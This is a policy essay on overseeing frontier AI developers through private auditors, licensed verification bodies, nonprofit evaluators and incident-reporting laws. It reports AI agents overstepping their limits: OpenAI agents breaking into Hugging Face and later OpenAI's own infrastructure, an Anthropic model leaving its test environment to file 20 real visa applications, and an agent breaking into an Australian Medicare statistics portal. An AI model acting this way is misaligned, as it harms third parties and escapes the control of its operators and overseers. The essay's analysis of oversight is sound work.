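Several legislatures want private auditors to do much of the work of checking the precautions that AI laws require. An auditor could run a *capability test* to measure what a model can do, a *compliance audit* to check whether a developer followed its own safety framework, or an *adequacy assessment* to judge whether the framework and safeguards reduce the risk enough.

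A developer might promise to keep a model off the internet if it can break into at least 10 of 50 practice networks. Staff test a new model, which breaks into 6, so they connect it to the internet. An auditor who confirms that they ran the test properly and followed the rule will find the developer compliant. But a model that gets into 12% of networks would have about a 72% chance (1 − 0.88^10) of getting into at least one if it tried ten real networks of similar difficulty. Someone assessing adequacy could reasonably conclude from the same test that the threshold of 10 was much too high, and the developer would then fail that assessment despite passing its compliance audit.

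### Regulatory markets

Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, proposed a much larger role for private bodies in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) and developed the proposal in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Government would set the outcome it wanted and license several private regulators, which could be companies or nonprofits. Each AI company would have to buy regulatory services from one of them. The regulator would turn the outcome into technical requirements and supervise the company directly.

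Clark and Hadfield hoped that a market of private regulators would attract money and talent to inventing better ways to regulate. The danger is that companies would choose the most lenient regulator. Clark and Hadfield answered that, to keep its licence, each regulator would have to show that it achieved the outcome the government set, so regulators would not compete on quality. Presumably they would compete on cost and convenience instead.

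Judging private regulators by results could work for driverless cars. The US has roughly 1.2 road deaths for every 100 million miles driven, so a fleet that drove 10 billion miles a year as safely as people do would have about 120 deaths. If one private regulator's fleet had 240, officials would notice within a year. But a frontier developer with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year would have about a 60% chance of going fifty years without one. Officials could not tell a good private regulator from a bad one by waiting for results, so they would have to judge its methods, the work Clark and Hadfield wanted to move to the market.

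### What California and Illinois passed

California's SB 813 began as something close to a regulatory market. The attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models as safe (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). If someone harmed by a certified model sued, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim could show otherwise. This would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification, even from a lenient body, because the legal protection did not depend on how strict the certifier was.

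Legislators removed both the certificates and the presumption. The law the governor approved on 9 September requires California's Government Operations Agency to write criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating *independent verification organizations* (IVOs). An IVO must show expertise in assessing AI risks and must manage its conflicts of interest. The company it assesses can pay it market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. But according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), developers don't have to hire an IVO, and a completed audit is relevant but not conclusive evidence in a lawsuit.

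An earlier draft covered audits of compliance with state law and, separately, assessments against an "advanced safety standard", according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The enacted definition of an audit mentions only the internal controls, processes and systems that a company needs to comply with state law. IVOs still need expertise in judging risk, but the state has not said how much risk is acceptable.

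The governor signed a companion law, AB 1405, on the same day. It creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence and integrity, according to CIO Dive. AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)* summarises a March version, which also had the agency handle reports of misconduct by auditors. California will therefore have official lists of auditors before it requires any frontier developer to use them.

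Illinois requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as one, whichever is later. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer must publish a summary of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires such audits.

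Lawyers describe the scope of the Illinois audit differently. Crowell & Moring say it examines model risks and mitigations, which sounds like an assessment of whether the mitigations are adequate. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an audit of the company's compliance with the Act and its internal controls. DLA Piper (2026) quotes the statute as requiring an "audit of compliance" with its section on safety frameworks. Under that wording, the developer in the example above would probably pass. A published summary reporting that result might easily lead the public to think the model was safe.

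### How the FRONTIER Act would work

The FRONTIER Act would require both kinds of audit, with different checkers. Every large developer would need a yearly compliance audit, much like the one in Illinois, starting a year after the Act became law. Very large developers would also need continuing adequacy assessments by an IVO with a federal licence. The U.S. House of Representatives text sets out the process:

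1. The IVO applies to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Its application must explain which tests and methods it will use, how it will keep them up to date, how it will prescribe fixes, and who will do the work.
2. The official may grant a licence only after finding that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan is adequate.
3. The developer gives the IVO the unredacted records, staff and systems it reasonably needs. The developer can impose confidentiality rules, but the IVO must describe any significant limit on its access in its report.
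4. At least every six months, the IVO judges whether the anticipated benefits of the developer's models outweigh their catastrophic risk, including the risk from internal use. It sends its report to the official and the developer at the same time.
5. The developer has 14 days to describe how it will respond to any recommended fixes. The IVO then has a week to say whether that is enough.
6. If the IVO determines that a model fails the test and poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, so that the Secretary can consider an emergency order.

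The official must revoke an IVO's licence if models it verified turn out not to meet the test. The IVO can keep its licence by showing that it identified the problem in a report and recommended adequate fixes, and that the models fell short because the developer did not make those fixes. Other grounds for revocation include obsolete methods, a misleading plan and loss of independence.

The access rules are good. IVOs would see much more than most evaluators do now, and the developer could not hide a bad report from the government. But the section on IVOs doesn't clearly oblige a developer to make the recommended fixes. The developer has to describe what it "has taken or intends to take", and could be fined for not answering or for lying. If it honestly answered that it intended to do nothing, the government could apparently force a change only if the risk was imminent or the company had broken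 some other rule. Congress could fix this by requiring the developer to make the changes or persuade the Under Secretary that they are unnecessary.

The assessments might also start late. Very large developers would have a year to hire an IVO after the Under Secretary licensed the first one with room for a client, but the bill sets no deadline for that first licence. If the bill became law in July 2027 and the rules took the full 180 days, the Under Secretary might license an IVO in mid-2028, and no developer would need one until mid-2029. If no applicant qualified, developers would never have to hire one.

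The benefit test is hard to apply. An IVO's staff might know a lot about hacking and viruses, but they would also have to estimate how much a model will benefit the economy, and much of the evidence would come from the company selling it. Small disagreements about risk could also reverse the verdict. If a model had $20 billion in expected benefits but might cause a $500 billion accident, an IVO that put the chance of the accident at 1% would expect $5 billion in damage and pass the model, while one that put it at 5% would expect $25 billion and fail it. Both IVOs could be honest and competent, but the developer would prefer to hire the one that would pass its model.

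### What an auditor gains from being strict

The revocation rule rewards an IVO for putting its warnings in writing. This is mostly good, because a written warning reaches the government as well as the company. But an IVO could protect itself by listing every conceivable weakness. If each report contained 80 recommendations, the Under Secretary would struggle to pick out the two that mattered. The IVO could then please its client with a reassuring conclusion and still cite the relevant recommendation after an accident. Ranking the recommendations by seriousness would help, and the Under Secretary could refuse to count a warning that the IVO had buried in a long list.

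The 72-hour period starts only when the IVO determines that there is an imminent danger. An IVO that suspects one but doesn't want to offend a client can put off that determination by ordering another month of tests. Congress could start the period at reasonable suspicion instead, but this would produce more false alarms.

The bill also largely protects IVOs from lawsuits. Victims could sue a licensed IVO over a catastrophe only if its willful misconduct caused death or serious injury, and they would need clear and convincing evidence. A company that lost $1 billion in property could not sue at all. Some protection is reasonable, because a small auditor could never pay for a catastrophe and might be unable to get insurance. But without negligence claims, the main risk for a careless IVO is losing its licence.

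Whether the threat of revocation is enough depends on how likely a bad assessment is to be discovered. Suppose an IVO has three clients, each worth $20 million in future profit, so its licence is worth $60 million. It has drafted a serious warning that would raise the chance of losing one client by 30 percentage points, so removing the warning saves it $6 million on average. If only an accident would expose the omission, and the chance of an accident is 2%, the IVO's expected loss from revocation is just $1.2 million. If there were also a 20% chance that the government would recheck the work and find the omission, the expected loss would rise by $12 million, and keeping the warning would be more profitable than removing it.

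*Both eyes open* (2023), a game-theory study of regulatory markets, also warned against paying private regulators only when they catch unsafe behaviour. It recommended paying them routinely unless the government finds that they missed something they should have caught. The FRONTIER Act's revocation rule works in roughly this way, but it depends on the government looking for missed dangers. The study assumed a government strong enough to enforce its rules.

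The bill lets the Under Secretary order extra assessments to reproduce an IVO's findings, but it doesn't require these assessments or say that a different IVO must do them.

### When the company being checked chooses its checker

The main objection to private auditing is that the developer chooses and pays the auditor. The bill forbids payments that depend on the result of a compliance audit, as Illinois and California do for their auditors. This prevents the crudest form of bribery, but an auditor can still expect to lose next year's contract after a harsh report. The bill does not stop a very large developer from replacing its IVO after such a report.

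Credit ratings are a famous example of this problem. A company or bank that sells bonds usually pays an agency such as Moody's to rate how likely the bonds are to default. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks selling complicated mortgage securities could approach several agencies and hire the most generous. In 2011 the US government's inquiry into the crisis reported that Moody's had eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it rated triple-A in 2006. Bad forecasts of house prices also contributed to this failure.

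Ratings of ordinary corporate bonds held up much better than ratings of mortgage securities, even though issuers paid for both. A few banks supplied most of the mortgage securities, so a rating agency that lost one client lost a lot of revenue, and the products were too new to have a long record. Frontier AI also has few large clients and a short record, which suggests that client payment is more dangerous here than in auditing generally.

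Accounting has had similar failures. Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001, paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, more for consulting and other services than for the audit. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and the German payments company Wirecard as warnings about auditors that earn most of their money from a few large clients.

The best evidence that a different arrangement can work comes from factories in India. In the state of Gujarat, industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator on a two-year experiment, which they describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. The 240 plants in the control group went on choosing and paying their own auditors. For the other 233, the researchers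 made four changes:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
- Independent agencies went back to a random selection of plants and measured the pollution again.
- In the second year, auditors also earned a bonus for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors commonly reported emissions just below the legal limit. For particulates, a common air pollutant, they reported that 7% of plants broke the limit when the true figure was 59%. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. The plants also polluted less, by about 0.21 standard deviations, or roughly a fifth of the typical variation between plants.

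This is strong evidence because the researchers assigned the plants at random and checked the auditors against real measurements. It also shows that better audits changed what the plants did, which matters more than the reports. But the experiment introduced the changes together, so it can't show precisely how much each one contributed. A government that copied only the fixed fee might see much less improvement.

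### Applying Gujarat to AI

A regulator could run a similar system for frontier developers. Each company would pay into a fund, and officials would assign it an auditor at random from a list of qualified ones and pay the auditor from the fund. Three-year assignments would make sense, because changing auditors every year would waste months on learning how the company works and expose its secrets to more people. Under this system, auditors would know that they couldn't lose the contract for writing a harsh report.

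Re-measuring is harder to copy, because it suits some AI audits better than others. In Gujarat, a second team could measure the same chimney. A second AI auditor could similarly rerun a capability test or read the same test logs, so rechecks would suit compliance audits well. But in an adequacy assessment, a second IVO might disagree with the first about whether the chance of an accident was 1% or 5%. Officials could punish an IVO for hiding evidence or ignoring an obvious danger, but it would be unfair to revoke its licence over an honest difference of judgement. Random assignment is therefore especially useful for adequacy assessments, because it stops developers from choosing the IVO most likely to give the judgement they prefer.

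Neither state's law nor the FRONTIER Act provides for random assignment or central payment. The Under Secretary might be able to introduce them through the Act's conflict-of-interest rules, which must ensure "adequate independence" from the AI industry. An IVO that earned all its income from developers would struggle to meet that standard if it were read strictly.

Brundage and colleagues, who support private auditing, accept that banning payment by results is not enough. In January they called for progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. Meanwhile, they want auditors to disclose their financial ties, use standard contracts and wait before taking jobs at companies they have audited. They also want a body, modelled on the board that Congress created for accounting firms after Enron, that would inspect auditors and could remove their accreditation.

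Brundage and colleagues also recommend limiting how much of an auditor's income can come from a single client, but such limits would be difficult to apply. Other professions often start to worry when one client provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. An auditor with equally large clients needs at least seven to keep each below 15%. If only five developers qualified as very large, an auditor that served nobody else would exceed a 15% limit even if it had all five as clients. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and suggest that the limit may have to be higher, or that auditors could take on clients outside frontier AI.

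They also propose four levels of assurance, so that readers of a report know how much the auditor relied on the company's word.

| Assurance level | What the auditors could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Differences between company documents and actual practice, hidden models | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2 | Hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud, problems in areas they did not sample | $1 million or more |
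| 3 | Tampering with the monitoring equipment, collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues describe the costs as loose estimates. They want level 1 to be the minimum for frontier AI and want the leading companies to reach level 2 soon. They consider the top two levels infeasible for now.

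Level 1 seems too low for the audits that Illinois requires. A compliance audit is meant to check whether a company's practice matches its documents, and a level 1 audit can miss a mismatch. A $1 million level 2 audit would cost a developer with $500 million in annual revenue 0.2% of that revenue, so the expense is a poor reason to accept less. Illinois requires generally accepted auditing standards, but frontier AI has no settled standards yet, so auditors will have considerable freedom to decide how thoroughly to investigate.

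### Whether enough competent auditors exist

Brundage and colleagues estimated that, at the end of 2025, specialised nonprofits and government institutes employed only a few hundred people full-time to evaluate frontier AI. Adequacy assessments alone would take 90 specialists if six developers each needed 15 throughout the year. Some existing specialists work for governments and couldn't easily move to an IVO. Many other experts own shares in AI companies, and Brundage and colleagues think people shouldn't lead audits of companies they own shares in. Demand is also growing, because the signatories of the White House Accord have agreed to hire auditors by the end of this month.

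The shortage is less serious for compliance audits. Accounting and security firms already know how to examine records, interview staff and test whether controls work, and they could hire AI specialists as subcontractors. Brundage and colleagues think this approach can probably achieve broad coverage at the lower assurance levels. Judging whether a biological safeguard is adequate requires much rarer knowledge, which auditors don't gain by being licensed. According to a summary by the Office of Rep. Trahan, the FRONTIER Act at least requires the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, to report each year on whether IVOs are independent and numerous enough.

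Auditors also need computing power. METR used about $400,000 of free OpenAI credits to investigate the Hugging Face breach, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on Senator Jerry McNerney's website. METR had to rely on a model from the same family as the one that took part in the attack. Free credits are a sensible way to pay for one urgent investigation, but a licensed auditor should have a budget that the company it audits can't withdraw.

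Speakers at the Washington panel on 1 December disagreed about what legislators should settle first. Doug Fiefia said that Utah legislators were considering mandatory audits and how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies choose and pay their auditors. He thought that the public strongly supported the audits but that legislators wanted to introduce them without expanding government. Matt Schruers, speaking for the technology industry, wanted legislators first to define what an audit would measure, perhaps using standards from the International Organization for Standardization. Alan Butler questioned whether federal agencies had enough expertise and coordination to oversee AI, Keith reports.

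Schruers has a good point about adequacy assessments, since auditors without a shared standard can reach opposite conclusions about the same model. The lack of a shared standard is a weaker reason to delay compliance audits, because auditors can check a developer against its own framework. Fiefia's hope of avoiding a larger government is only partly realistic. Private auditors can do most of the auditing, but the Gujarat reforms relied on people outside the plants' control to assign the auditors, pay them and recheck their reports. A state that won't pay for that supervision would probably end up with something closer to Gujarat's old system.

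## Nonprofit evaluators and watchdogs

Nonprofits can test models, investigate incidents and criticise companies without a government licence, but they have no power to demand information or impose penalties. Evaluators such as METR usually get much more access than watchdogs such as the Midas Project (which tracks whether AI companies keep their promises), but they often have to let the company review what they publish.

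| Role | What a nonprofit can do alone | What it needs from others |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models | Probe models that anyone can use | Early access, and versions without safety filters |
| Investigating incidents | Piece together public evidence | The company's logs and staff |
| Writing standards | Publish tests and model policies | A company or government to adopt them |
| Scoring companies | Compare published policies | Evidence of what companies do in private |
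| Alleging violations | Complain to officials and the press | An official to investigate and seek a penalty |
| Supporting whistleblowers | Help an employee find a lawyer | Laws against retaliation |
| Lobbying | Draft bills and brief legislators | Votes |

Nonprofits may have had their largest effect so far by writing standards. METR, then called ARC Evals, was promoting safety frameworks in the same month that Anthropic published its first one. California has since required large developers to have them.

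### Investigating OpenAI with OpenAI's permission

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI let three outsiders, Hjalmar Wijk, Ajeya Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt, examine what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of the investigation in unusual detail. Wijk and Cotra work at METR. Greenblatt, who joined them as a contractor, is chief scientist at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep control of AI systems that might misbehave.

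On 29 July they agreed with OpenAI on seven questions and a two-day visit. Six of the questions resembled ones that METR had proposed for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the hacking benchmark had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The company also chose the period they would study, 26 June to 13 July.

OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators raised questions about this data, OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in total, and gave them a fuller set of 1,196 transcripts. To check for gaps, they picked 100 random messages that the agents had sent one another and looked for the transcript behind each. They estimated that the agents in their data had sent well over 95% of the relevant messages. This is a good check, but the messages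 also came from OpenAI, so it wouldn't detect transcripts that a company had withheld along with their messages.

Wijk and colleagues spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. But they couldn't query the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had also closed to its own researchers, or search the company's systems themselves. They had also agreed not to assess several subjects:

- the agents' use of similar message boards during training since May;
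- the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure;
- how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked;
- whether its planned fixes were adequate.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except a general description of the terms. The investigators quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning in their private report, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so they paraphrased some of the others. In return, they could state at the top whether OpenAI had removed anything important without an explanation in the text, and they wrote that it had not.

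The report is credible on what the agents did, partly because its findings embarrassed OpenAI, but it doesn't show whether the company is now safe. When California sued OpenAI in November, a company spokesman listed the publication of independent reports among the company's responses to the incident, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). That is a fair point about openness, but readers could easily mistake an account of the agents' behaviour for approval of OpenAI's precautions.

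California's attorney general, who has subpoena power, apparently obtained much less from OpenAI than METR did. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general. A company has reason to be more open with METR, because whatever it gives the state may become evidence against it. However, the state can ask a judge to enforce a subpoena, whereas METR could not have compelled OpenAI to cooperate.

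METR wants future investigations to go further, with outsiders tracing misbehaviour to the training that caused it and judging whether the developer's fixes would work, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months, and suggests that narrower investigations, like the one in August, could establish the basic facts sooner.

### The Midas Project's complaint

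OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* said the company was treating the model as High for cybersecurity, its first launch in that category, though it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold. The Midas Project claimed that OpenAI's safety framework therefore required special safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. It said OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place. If so, OpenAI had broken its own framework and therefore SB 53.

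*OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. The company called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in tests, and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group agreed. But OpenAI also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests.

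The Midas Project replied that an older, weaker OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for autonomous work, and that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguous rule before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a nonprofit that helped draft SB 53, said the documents didn't look ambiguous to him.

The complaint about timing is strong. OpenAI clarified the wording in the safety report it published with the model, and a company that can do this can reinterpret almost any inconvenient promise just when the promise applies. The question of autonomy is harder to judge because nobody outside OpenAI has the full test results. SB 53 leaves penalties to the attorney general, whose office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation. As of early December, the office does not appear to have announced a finding on the claim.

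Fortune (2026) reported in July that experts had questioned the same safeguards again after the Hugging Face breach. The state's November lawsuit also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies. But the suit centres on the breach and similar incidents, and the state brought it under laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) noted that no court had ruled on the allegations. So the suit doesn't show that the Midas Project was right in February, though it suggests that the group had picked a subject worth investigating.

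An official who takes up a complaint may also settle for less than the complainants want. A petition on the San Francisco Foundation's website asked California's attorney general to halt OpenAI's restructuring and transfer its charitable assets to independent nonprofits. In October 2025 the attorney general let the restructuring go ahead with conditions.

Watchdogs can also become targets. In 2025 OpenAI used its legal dispute with Elon Musk to subpoena Encode and the Midas Project, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. Calvin said OpenAI demanded his communications with California lawmakers about SB 53. OpenAI also used the subpoena to ask who funded Encode. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, said his group had to produce all its communications with journalists, lawmakers and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI's chief strategy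 officer, Jason Kwon, replied that Encode had sided with Musk in the case and that the company wanted to uncover possible ties to competitors. OpenAI could reasonably ask whether a rival was paying its critics without demanding all their communications with journalists. Joshua Achiam, another OpenAI executive, said publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

### Lobbying in California and Brussels

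Nonprofits can lobby without access to a company, and they have been good at it. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee listed Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action as sponsors of SB 53. In California, a bill's sponsors are usually the outside groups that propose it or help write it.

Europe already has a law, so nonprofits there are lobbying for its enforcement. The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain wrote the November open letter to the European Council, which brings together the leaders of the member states, urging the EU to build the capacity to check companies' claims. Researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell joined them. According to Uuk, the groups wanted the EU to follow its information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also asked EU leaders to back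 Canada's proposal for an international Technology Stability Board, and argued that their demands would benefit European companies.

The Commission enforces the AI Act, not the European Council, so the letter could mainly help by giving the Commission political support for confronting American companies. It is hard to credit the letter with the Commission's latest questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, since the Commission was already seeking information from both in October.

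Nonprofits can also formally advise the European Commission through the AI Act's Advisory Forum, though the Forum can't make the Commission act. In November, the Forum elected two co-chairs, one from the nonprofit Center for Democracy and Technology Europe and one from Starkdata, a Portuguese AI company.

### Money, careers and access

A nonprofit funded by donations does not have to depend on fees from the companies it examines. METR took no payment from OpenAI for the August investigation, although it accepted free use of OpenAI's models. In 2024, METR received about $17 million through the Audacious Project, which pools money from philanthropists.

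Donors can have conflicts of interest too, because some of the people who worry most about AI have also invested in it. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, led Anthropic's first major funding round in 2021. In the institute's July 2025 AI Safety Index, which grades developers, Anthropic received the highest mark, a C+. Outside experts assigned the grades, and SaferAI also ranked Anthropic first using different criteria, so the result may well be fair. But an organisation that scores companies should publish its founders' and donors' investments next to the scores.

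Staff who used to work at AI companies create a similar difficulty. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI, and experience like hers helps an evaluator know which records to ask for. Banning former employees would leave too few competent people, so the limits on shareholdings and later jobs that Brundage and colleagues propose for auditors would suit nonprofit evaluators better.

Dependence on access seems a more serious problem than money or careers. Wijk and colleagues wrote that METR's work relies on strong relationships with companies. They worried that a harsh process might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and said this affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, though they stood by their conclusions. OpenAI didn't have to threaten anyone for this to happen. An evaluator with a legal right to return would still want good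 relations with the company, but would have much less to lose by upsetting it.

Confidentiality terms give companies more direct influence over what evaluators publish. METR tested GPT-5 before its 2025 release under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report. METR judged the model unlikely to pose a catastrophic risk. OpenAI may not have changed anything important, but readers have less reason to trust a favorable finding when the company could have blocked the report.

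### Guaranteed access and legal protection

The law could require AI companies to give outside evaluators access, so that evaluators wouldn't depend on being invited. The EU's Digital Services Act already has a similar rule for social media. National regulators approve researchers who are independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and can keep data secure. Very large platforms must then give these researchers the data they need to study certain risks to society. A platform can object that this would expose trade secrets or create a serious security weakness, but it must suggest another way to provide the data.

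Under the EU AI Act, the Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a frontier model on its behalf and require the developer to give access. A nonprofit could presumably do this work, but only if the Commission appointed it.

Companies may sue people who test their models without an invitation, or close their accounts, because a tester has to act somewhat like an attacker to find out whether a chatbot would help one. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed two protections. Under a legal safe harbour, companies would promise not to sue people who test in good faith and disclose flaws responsibly. Under a technical safe harbour, companies would not suspend those people's accounts, perhaps on condition that a university or another trusted body had vetted the testers.

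These would be voluntary promises, and existing law protects testers only in part. In 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main federal hacking law. That policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and it may not cover someone who tests whether a chatbot gives dangerous biology advice. Congress could pass a law protecting testers who avoid other people's data, report serious flaws privately and give the company time to fix them before publishing.

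Companies can reasonably object that criminals would pose as researchers. Their automated filters can't distinguish users by intention, and OpenAI's cybersecurity filters blocked even the investigators of the Hugging Face breach until the company switched the filters off. Vetting testers in advance would solve much of this problem. For the most sensitive work, testers could work on the company's premises, as METR did, so that model weights never left the building.

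Trade secrets are a weaker objection to confidential testing than to publication. xAI sued California in December 2025 over a law that makes developers disclose information about their training data, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It argued that the data was valuable because it was not public. But information shown to three people under a confidentiality agreement is still not public. Developers have a legitimate interest in limiting what testers publish, because rivals could train their own models on large amounts of an agent's reasoning, but a few dozen short quotations would be of little use for that.

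### The hospital precedent

A law that guarantees access must also specify who gets it, and one option is to give a nonprofit an official role. The United States tried this with hospitals. In 1965, when Congress created Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people, it accepted accreditation by a nonprofit now called the Joint Commission as proof that a hospital met most of the programme's conditions. Medical and hospital associations had founded the commission in 1951, so the government could use its inspectors instead of hiring thousands of its own.

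In 2004 the Government Accountability Office compared the Joint Commission's findings with those of state inspectors who had visited 500 of the same hospitals. The state inspectors found serious deficiencies at 157 hospitals, and the Joint Commission had missed them at 123 of those. The Joint Commission was a nonprofit, but hospitals paid for its inspections. In 2008 Congress ended its guaranteed status as an accreditor, and it now has to apply to the federal government for approval like any other.

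The Joint Commission's record is a reason for caution, but it doesn't rule out giving nonprofits a public function. Investigating incidents seems the best place to start, because METR and Redwood have already shown that a small team can establish useful facts within weeks. Officials would set the questions. They would also choose and pay the investigators and recheck their work, much as in the Gujarat reforms. Rechecking matters because state inspectors' visits revealed what the Joint Commission had missed.

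Government officials should keep the power to decide penalties. In 2025 the US Supreme Court allowed a nonprofit corporation to help run a federal telecommunications fund because a government agency kept final authority over decisions. A court would probably check for the same government authority if a nonprofit helped enforce AI rules.

A nonprofit with this role should also stop lobbying on the rules it helps enforce. Encode helped write SB 53 and then publicly disputed OpenAI's claim to have followed it, which is normal for an advocate. If the state had appointed Encode to investigate that claim, OpenAI would have had good reason to object.

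## How a regulator learns of danger: incident reports, information requests and whistleblowers

An environmental inspector can test the river downstream of a factory suspected of polluting, but a regulator of frontier AI usually has no similar evidence to collect. If an AI agent breaks into someone's computer during a test, the best record of what it did is in the developer's logs, which only the developer's staff can read. The victim may find traces of the break-in without knowing a model was responsible, or may find nothing. The developer also knows what its unreleased models can do, which safeguards failed in testing and which engineers objected.

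Officials can learn of danger by requiring companies to report incidents, demanding answers to specific questions, examining models themselves or hearing from employees. Incident reports and companies' answers help only if the company has noticed the problem, and sometimes it hasn't.

### What a developer has to report

California's SB 53 gives a developer 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The law covers four kinds of incident:

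- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception don't count.

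The first three require actual harm, so if a foreign spy stole the weights of a frontier model, the developer would apparently not have to tell California until somebody was hurt.

New York's law largely follows California's definitions, but from January it will allow only 72 hours to report an incident. The Paypers describes the Illinois requirements, which start at the same time, as similar to California's.

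Under the EU AI Act, developers must report serious incidents "without undue delay". These include deaths, serious harm to health or property, and violations of fundamental rights. The Code of Practice sets deadlines, which start when the company learns that its model was involved. The company then has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious harm.

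Another approach is to make companies report what a model did, whether or not it hurt anyone. In October, three US federal agencies published voluntary guidance on "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions nobody told it to take and compromises the limits or oversight its operator had put in place. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) gives the example of an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. Nobody was hurt and the department processed none of the applications, so California's first three categories would not apply. A regulator would still want to know, because an agent that leaves its test environment to file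 visa forms could also leave it to do something worse.

### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, early on the 19th in Australia, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and copied public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next, using nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament.

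| Stage | Dates in Australia | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has noticed | 19 June to 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI knows but Australia doesn't | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
| An agency has OpenAI's email, but the prime minister's office doesn't know | 10 to 19 September | 9 |

Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) dates OpenAI's discovery to 11 August, though the difference may only reflect time zones. The copied data was aggregated, and OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached personal information.

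OpenAI would have missed the deadline under any of these laws, but it is doubtful that any of them required a report.

| Law | Would the Medicare access have counted? | Deadline, if so |
|---|---|---|
| California | Probably not, because nobody was hurt and nothing published suggests that the agent deceived OpenAI | 27 August |
| New York, had it been in force | Probably not, for the same reasons | 15 August |
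| EU Code of Practice | Possibly, if the portal had been European and the breach serious enough | 17 August |
| Planned Australian AI Standards | Probably | Not yet set |

Existing Australian privacy law would not have helped much either. It requires organisations that hold personal information to report breaches, but here the data wasn't personal and it was the intruder's owner who knew about the breach. A report to California would have gone to a state emergency office, and Australia might still not have been told.

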